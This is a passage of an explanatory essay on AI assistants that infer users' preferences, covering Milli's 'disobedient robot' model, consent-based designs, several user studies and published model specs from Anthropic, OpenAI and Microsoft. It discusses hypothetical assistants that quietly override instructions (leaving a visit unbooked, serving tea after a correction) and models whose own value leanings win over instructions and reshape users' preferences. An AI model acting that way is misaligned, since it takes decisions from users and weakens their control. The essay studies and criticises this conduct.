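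Sometimes the directive doesn't cover the situation that arises. Margo's document concerned life-threatening illness, so it gives no reason to withhold painkillers or leave a broken wrist untreated. The Dutch woman planned for entering a nursing home and for choosing her own moment, but by the time she had to enter the home, she could no longer choose. People writing directives can reduce this problem by stating what they want if they later seem content, if they resist, and if they can no longer ask.

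## Software that acts on what it infers about its user

Suppose the teacher uses an AI assistant that can read her email and calendar and carry out tasks for her (developers call such software an agent). She tells it to book a visit from the estate agent on Thursday at six. Its records show that she has cancelled three earlier visits and that her choir meets on Thursdays at six. The assistant has much the same evidence as her daughter about what the teacher wants, and it could act on that evidence without the teacher noticing.

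### What an assistant could follow

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), distinguishes several things that an AI system might follow. Software that acts on what it infers about its user produces different results depending on which of these it follows.

| What it follows | Meaning | What happens to the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she literally tells it to do | It books Thursday at six, during choir practice |
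| Intentions | What she means by the instruction | It books the first evening she is free |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | It books nothing, because she usually cancels |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | It books a visit only if she would still want to move after learning what a flat on the coast costs |
| Wellbeing | What is best for her | It books a visit only if she would be better off by the sea |

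*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) quotes a further option that Gabriel favours, doing what is morally right by the standards of the individual or society. This option matters most when a request affects other people.

Few users would object if an assistant followed their intentions instead of their literal words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. She probably doesn't want an extremely long layover, even if she forgot to rule one out. An assistant that avoids the layover is still carrying out her instruction. But an assistant that books no visit for the teacher, because she usually cancels, has replaced her decision with its own conclusion. She might not find out, since she could easily assume the estate agent was busy.

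### A robot that disobeys for its owner's benefit

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), the computer scientist Smitha Milli and colleagues asked whether a robot could serve its owner better by sometimes disobeying her. In their model, the robot can't observe its owner's preferences. Her orders usually fit those preferences, but she makes mistakes. The robot treats each order as evidence of what she prefers, updates its estimate, and takes the action that best fits that estimate.

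Researchers often describe an imperfect chooser of this kind with a formula called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice *c* depends on its expected value to the person, E[*U*(*c*)]:

P(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* E[*U*(*c*)])

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that *β* measures how rational the person is. At zero she chooses at random, and as *β* grows she comes closer to always choosing what is best for her.

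A made-up example shows why disobedience can help. A woman prefers either tea or coffee, and her robot starts by assigning equal probability to each. She orders her preferred drink 75% of the time, so each order for tea triples the odds that she prefers tea, and each order for coffee divides them by three. After her first order, the drink she asked for is more likely to be the one she prefers, so the robot obeys. After seven orders for tea and two for coffee, the odds are 3⁵, or 243 to 1, in favour of tea. If she then orders coffee, the odds fall only to 81 to 1, so the robot makes her tea.

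An obedient robot would bring her the right drink 75% of the time, while the robot that infers her preference is right about 95% of the time by the ninth order. Milli and colleagues showed more generally that a robot that infers its owner's preferences can do better than one that follows orders literally if the owner is not perfectly rational.

But this depends on the robot having a good model of its owner. Suppose the woman never makes a mistake, but likes tea in the morning and coffee after lunch, and the robot's model leaves out the time of day. If seven of her nine orders were in the morning, the robot reaches the same odds of 243 to 1 and starts bringing her tea every afternoon. An obedient robot would get every drink right. The disobedient robot reaches such high odds because it has compared only two explanations, both of which are false.

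Protesting doesn't help her much either. After the tenth order, she says, "No, I said coffee." If the robot treats this as another order, the odds are still 27 to 1 in favour of tea. A waiter would recognise it as a correction that settles what he should bring. A designer can give a robot the same rule, but the rule has to come from outside its estimate of her preferences.

Milli and colleagues studied robots that were wrong about which features of the world their owners cared about, or about how rational their owners were. They also looked for ways a robot could detect that its model was wrong. They suggested that robots might sometimes decide not to obey, but should err on the side of obedience. The robots in their model could only obey or disobey, and a robot that can also ask a question, as the brother could about the walking holiday, will often do better.

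Later researchers tried to make such systems model human error more realistically. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, some added known psychological biases to the model, while others had the system learn a person's biases along with her preferences. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann found that the same behaviour can fit many combinations of preferences and mistakes, which makes it hard to learn both from behaviour. It can even fit the absurd theory that a person is always trying to frustrate her own preferences, and favouring simpler theories doesn't reliably rule that theory out.

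The teacher's assistant has this problem on a small scale. The cancelled visits fit more than one theory, as did the postponed appointments her daughter noticed, and a fourth cancellation wouldn't show which theory is right. The assistant can choose between them only by assuming something about which of her actions are mistakes, or by asking her.

### Acting only on informed consent

Software could instead start from consent rather than preferences. A household robot designed this way would do nothing until it was confident that its owner wanted something done and understood the consequences. It would ask clarifying questions only if she had agreed to discuss her commands. It wouldn't pry into her private life, even if that were the quickest way to learn what she values, because she didn't agree to that when she asked for help with the shopping.

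Acting on someone's informed preferences and requiring their consent lead to different actions in a thought experiment about a golem, an artificial creature that hates every moment of its life but sincerely believes that it loves living. If the golem thought for long enough, it would realise that it would rather be dead. A robot that acted on this informed preference would kill it. A robot that needed consent might talk to the golem about what it wanted, but would not kill it or try to persuade it to die.

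An advantage of this proposal is that when the robot makes a mistake, it will usually do too little. But the robot still has to infer what its owner has consented to. If she takes cream in her coffee, she doesn't want to approve the cream every morning, let alone each movement of the robot's arm. And if she says yes because someone is threatening her, she hasn't consented. To know that her consent is informed, the robot also has to work out what she believes as well as what she wants, which is at least as hard as inferring her preferences alone.

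She also cannot understand every consequence of what she agrees to. When the robot goes out to buy bananas, it changes the future in more ways than anyone could list for her. It needs her agreement only to the consequences that matter, so it has to know something about what matters to her. One suggested remedy is to require more confidence for more important actions, so that in practice the robot would need explicit consent for anything serious. But the robot would still have to judge what is serious. A valuation looks like a routine appointment, but the teacher may feel that it is the start of leaving.

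The consent rule is still the better one for competent adults. Both approaches require the software to guess, but the teacher can say whether she agrees to this visit, while there may not yet be an answer to whether she would be happier by the sea. The rule is less useful for small children or people who lack capacity, because they may need care that they can't give informed consent to, as when a baby needs a nappy change.

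### Preferences as the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should not treat satisfying a person's preferences as the basic aim. They accept that this aim works for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how much comfort they would give up to save money. But it works badly for an assistant that helps someone with many parts of her life over several years. People form preferences from their values and reasons, often in response to the people around them, and the preferences change.

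Some of these changes are easy to accommodate. If the teacher learns that the coast is damp in winter, her assistant can follow her better-informed preference. But she might come to love her town because she has stayed there, or take up sailing to become someone who belongs by the sea. In those cases neither preference is better informed than the other, so asking what she would want with more information doesn't tell the assistant which to follow.

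Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that revealed preferences mix values with impulse purchases, social pressure and addiction. Someone who puts her career before her relationships behaves the same way whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. Economists have tried to exclude choices that people make under distorting conditions, but they can't tell from the choices alone which conditions are distorting.

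Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that developers train a general assistant to meet the standards of a good human assistant. Society would have to negotiate those standards. The assistant would not assume that it knew what a user values, or that her wishes in one part of life applied to another. When two options were hard to compare, it would help her understand them without deciding which was better. It would also let her values change without manipulating them.

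This suits the teacher well, since staying and going may be good in ways that nobody can measure on one scale. It is less clear what should happen when she gives an instruction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. This could mean that the assistant should mention the choir before it books Thursday, as a good human assistant would. But if it means that the assistant may leave the visit unbooked without telling her, then the assistant has the fault they criticise in other systems, with values in place of preferences.

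### Learning from choices or from words

Ellis and Huang tested whether people convey what they want to an AI agent better by making choices or by describing their preferences. They analysed results from 267 American adults recruited online. Each person first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a guaranteed payment and a chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They had at least a minute to write and could see their earlier choices. Their bonus could depend on what the agent chose, so they had a reason to write carefully.

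Finally, they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agents' predictions. The researchers gave one agent only the earlier choices and another only the written instructions. Both ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5.

| What the agent had | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
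| A description that Claude wrote from the person's earlier choices | 73% |
| The 13 earlier choices | 74% |

People's earlier choices did better than their written instructions for 46% of people, worse for 28% and equally well for 27%. Two earlier choices on suitable questions were enough to match the written instructions. Much of the difference seems to come from the difficulty of writing such instructions, because Claude's descriptions, which were more than six times as long as what people wrote, did almost as well as the choices.

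The average advantage of three percentage points is small, and an agent that knew nothing about the person was already right 65% of the time. When Ellis and Huang asked people to pick one of the two agents, 56% of those for whom the choice mattered picked the more accurate one, which is not clearly better than chance. A developer therefore can't rely on users to know whether an agent should learn from their words or their behaviour.

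Ellis and Huang counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the person later chose. The studies of patients' relatives instead counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the patient said. Suppose someone thinks she is too timid with money and writes that the agent should take more risks. If she then chooses timidly again, an agent that followed her instructions would score worse, although it might be doing what she wants. Ellis and Huang accept that the results are harder to interpret when people are impatient or want to make a good impression.

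The written instructions also described taste only in general terms. Nobody told the agent to take a particular lottery and then saw it choose the other one. The experiment gives an agent good reason to look at past choices when its instructions leave something open, such as which flight to book, but no reason to disregard an instruction about what it is doing.

Ellis and Huang also gave some agents both the choices and the written instructions, and looked at cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. The agent running on Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these cases, while one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. A user who switched between these models would change how much weight her agent gave her written instructions, probably without realising it.

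### From choices to motives

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Dawn, an agent that records what someone does on a computer and infers why they do it. Dawn groups its observations, proposes motives that could explain them, and looks for broader patterns among the motives. If a student keeps asking a chatbot to do her homework, for example, Dawn might infer that she wants to learn the subject but has taken on too much. It could then offer to set aside time for her to study instead of doing the next assignment for her.

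Dawn observed 12 people's screens for at least four days each. The participants then rated 140 proposed actions, half from Dawn and half from an agent that had only the facts relevant to the task. On a scale from 1 to 7, Dawn's proposals scored 4.60 for addressing people's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for the other agent's. Both sets of proposals scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny and people rated proposals that they were free to reject. Dawn also wrongly implied to one participant that the time he spent cooking with friends was a problem because it conflicted with his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time, but not that he should cook less. Another participant thought that some of Dawn's conclusions were wrong because it had watched her only during her spring break. If Dawn had been rearranging their calendars without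 asking, it might have cut his time with friends and planned her term around what she did on spring break.

### Agreement is not permission

An agent that understood someone's values perfectly would still need that person's permission to act on their behalf. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people are more willing to give that permission to an AI adviser that shares their values. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers.

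In one dilemma, someone has to choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. Suppose a participant's answers ranked caring for others above achievement. One adviser would tell her to go to the party because being there shows that she cares. A second would also tell her to go, but for the sake of her reputation. The third would appeal to caring but tell her to stay at home, since she would be a better friend in the long run if she didn't overstretch herself.

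Participants chose the third adviser, which shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, in 40% of cases. They chose the adviser that matched on both in 31% and the one that matched only on the decision in 29%. They may have wanted to hear a different view from someone who cared about the same things. Park and colleagues may also have mispredicted what participants would decide, since they inferred this from the values measured by the questionnaire and never asked them.

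The participants then considered new tasks, such as replying to an apology, giving money to charity and screening job candidates. This time they could turn down all three advisers. They did so in 12% of cases when the adviser would only give advice, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The advice and action questions concerned the same six tasks, so the increase from 12% to 38% probably reflects the adviser's role. The drafting questions concerned different tasks, so the 27% figure is harder to compare.

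Among people who did let an adviser act, none of the three advisers was clearly more popular than the others, not even the one built to match their values on both counts. People with stronger values were more likely to refuse advice and drafts, but not clearly more likely to refuse action. These choices were hypothetical, and people may behave differently when an assistant offers to do a tedious job for them that evening. Still, a developer who finds that users agree with an assistant's advice shouldn't assume that they want it to act.

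### What developers tell their models to do

Developers now publish documents that describe how their models should treat users. *Claude's Constitution*, published by Anthropic, distinguishes being helpful from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". It says helpfulness should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions", but should also treat them as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". Care for the teacher's deep interests gives Claude a reason to tell her about the choir and the cancelled visits, while respect for her ability to decide gives it a reason to book the visit if she still wants it.

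Anthropic generally prefers to train good judgement instead of giving Claude strict rules, and accepts that this makes Claude's behaviour less predictable. Judgement helps Claude work out what a vague request means, but it is less reassuring to someone who wants to know in advance that Claude will respect her decision. A good friend might use her judgement about whether to mention the choir, but she wouldn't decide whether the teacher may sell her own house.

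OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Model Spec the company's framework for how its models should "follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect user freedom, and behave safely". When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it described one part as balancing "user autonomy with precautions to avoid facilitating harm or abuse". Respecting a user's freedom suggests that some decisions are hers to make, whereas balancing her autonomy suggests that it is one consideration among several. Balancing is easy to defend when she asks for help to hurt someone else, but harder when she is the only person at risk.

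Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the company has not trained any models on it and plans to use a revised version from 2027. The code takes priority over the policies of the business running the model, which take priority over the user's instructions. Models must also respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. If this applies to users, the teacher's "stop" has stronger protection than her "go ahead", much as a patient can refuse an operation but can't always demand one.

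Microsoft plans to test whether a model declines to make or carry out high-stakes personal decisions for a user, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). If the teacher asks whether she should sell, an assistant respects her authority by leaving the decision to her. But if she has already decided to sell and asks it to send the contract to her solicitor, refusing gets in her way. It could reasonably ask her to confirm first, because a signed contract is hard to undo.

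ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that Microsoft has also asked the public how to be "more concrete about the meaning of 'human flourishing'". Until Microsoft has an answer, a model that put a user's flourishing before her request would rely on whatever idea of a good life it picked up in training.

All three companies want their models to consider more than the literal request and to respect the user's freedom or control. They differ more in method: Anthropic relies mainly on judgement, while Microsoft's draft sets out a fixed order of authority and tests for particular behaviour. A simple rule would combine the two aims when the decision is the user's own: the assistant may use what it infers to decide what to tell or ask her, but not whether to carry out her instruction.

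### What changes when the helper is software

The daughter can misread only one mother, but if ten million people use the same assistant and it misreads one in a hundred of them, it misreads 100,000 people. Relatives as a group also make many mistakes, but not all in the same direction, since one daughter wants her mother close by and another is eager for her to move. A single model's mistakes may be biased in the same direction for every user.

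In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in three language models that anyone can download. Without special instructions, all three favoured independence over security, and concern for everyone's welfare over personal power. They then instructed the models to favour one value or the other in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user who might push the opposite way. When the instruction and the user conflicted, the value the model already favoured usually prevailed. Instructions that seemed to work at first often lost their effect after a few turns.

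The study's users were AI models, and its three assistants were smaller than the leading ones, so the results may not apply to the assistants people use every day. If they do, an assistant might encourage thousands of cautious people to take a chance on the coast. Each would see only her own conversation, where the advice would seem to be about her.

However, a developer can see the pattern and correct it for everyone at once. The prediction test that the daughter should run is also easier with software, because an assistant can record its guesses automatically. But the developer may have its own reasons for preferring some answers, as the daughter does because she would like her mother to live nearby. Edelman and colleagues point to recommendation systems that keep people scrolling because the company measures success by how long they stay.

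Software can also change the preferences it is trying to infer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system built to satisfy people's current preferences may change them. It can sometimes do this just by telling people what it has concluded. The participant who cooked with his friends began to wonder whether his life was in disarray after Dawn criticised him. For a short time, people in the Singapore experiment came to prefer faces that a computer told them they had chosen. An assistant that tells someone every week that she isn't the adventurous type has many more chances to persuade her.

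It can have the same effect without telling her anything. Suppose the teacher rarely opens adverts for coastal flats, so her assistant stops showing them to her. She then opens none, which raises the assistant's estimate of the chance that she has lost interest. Its prediction is now accurate partly because it stopped showing her the adverts. The developer could check for this by continuing to show the adverts to a random selection of users who had agreed to take part, and seeing whether their interest lasted longer. The teacher could run a simpler check by telling the assistant to stop filtering the adverts for a month.
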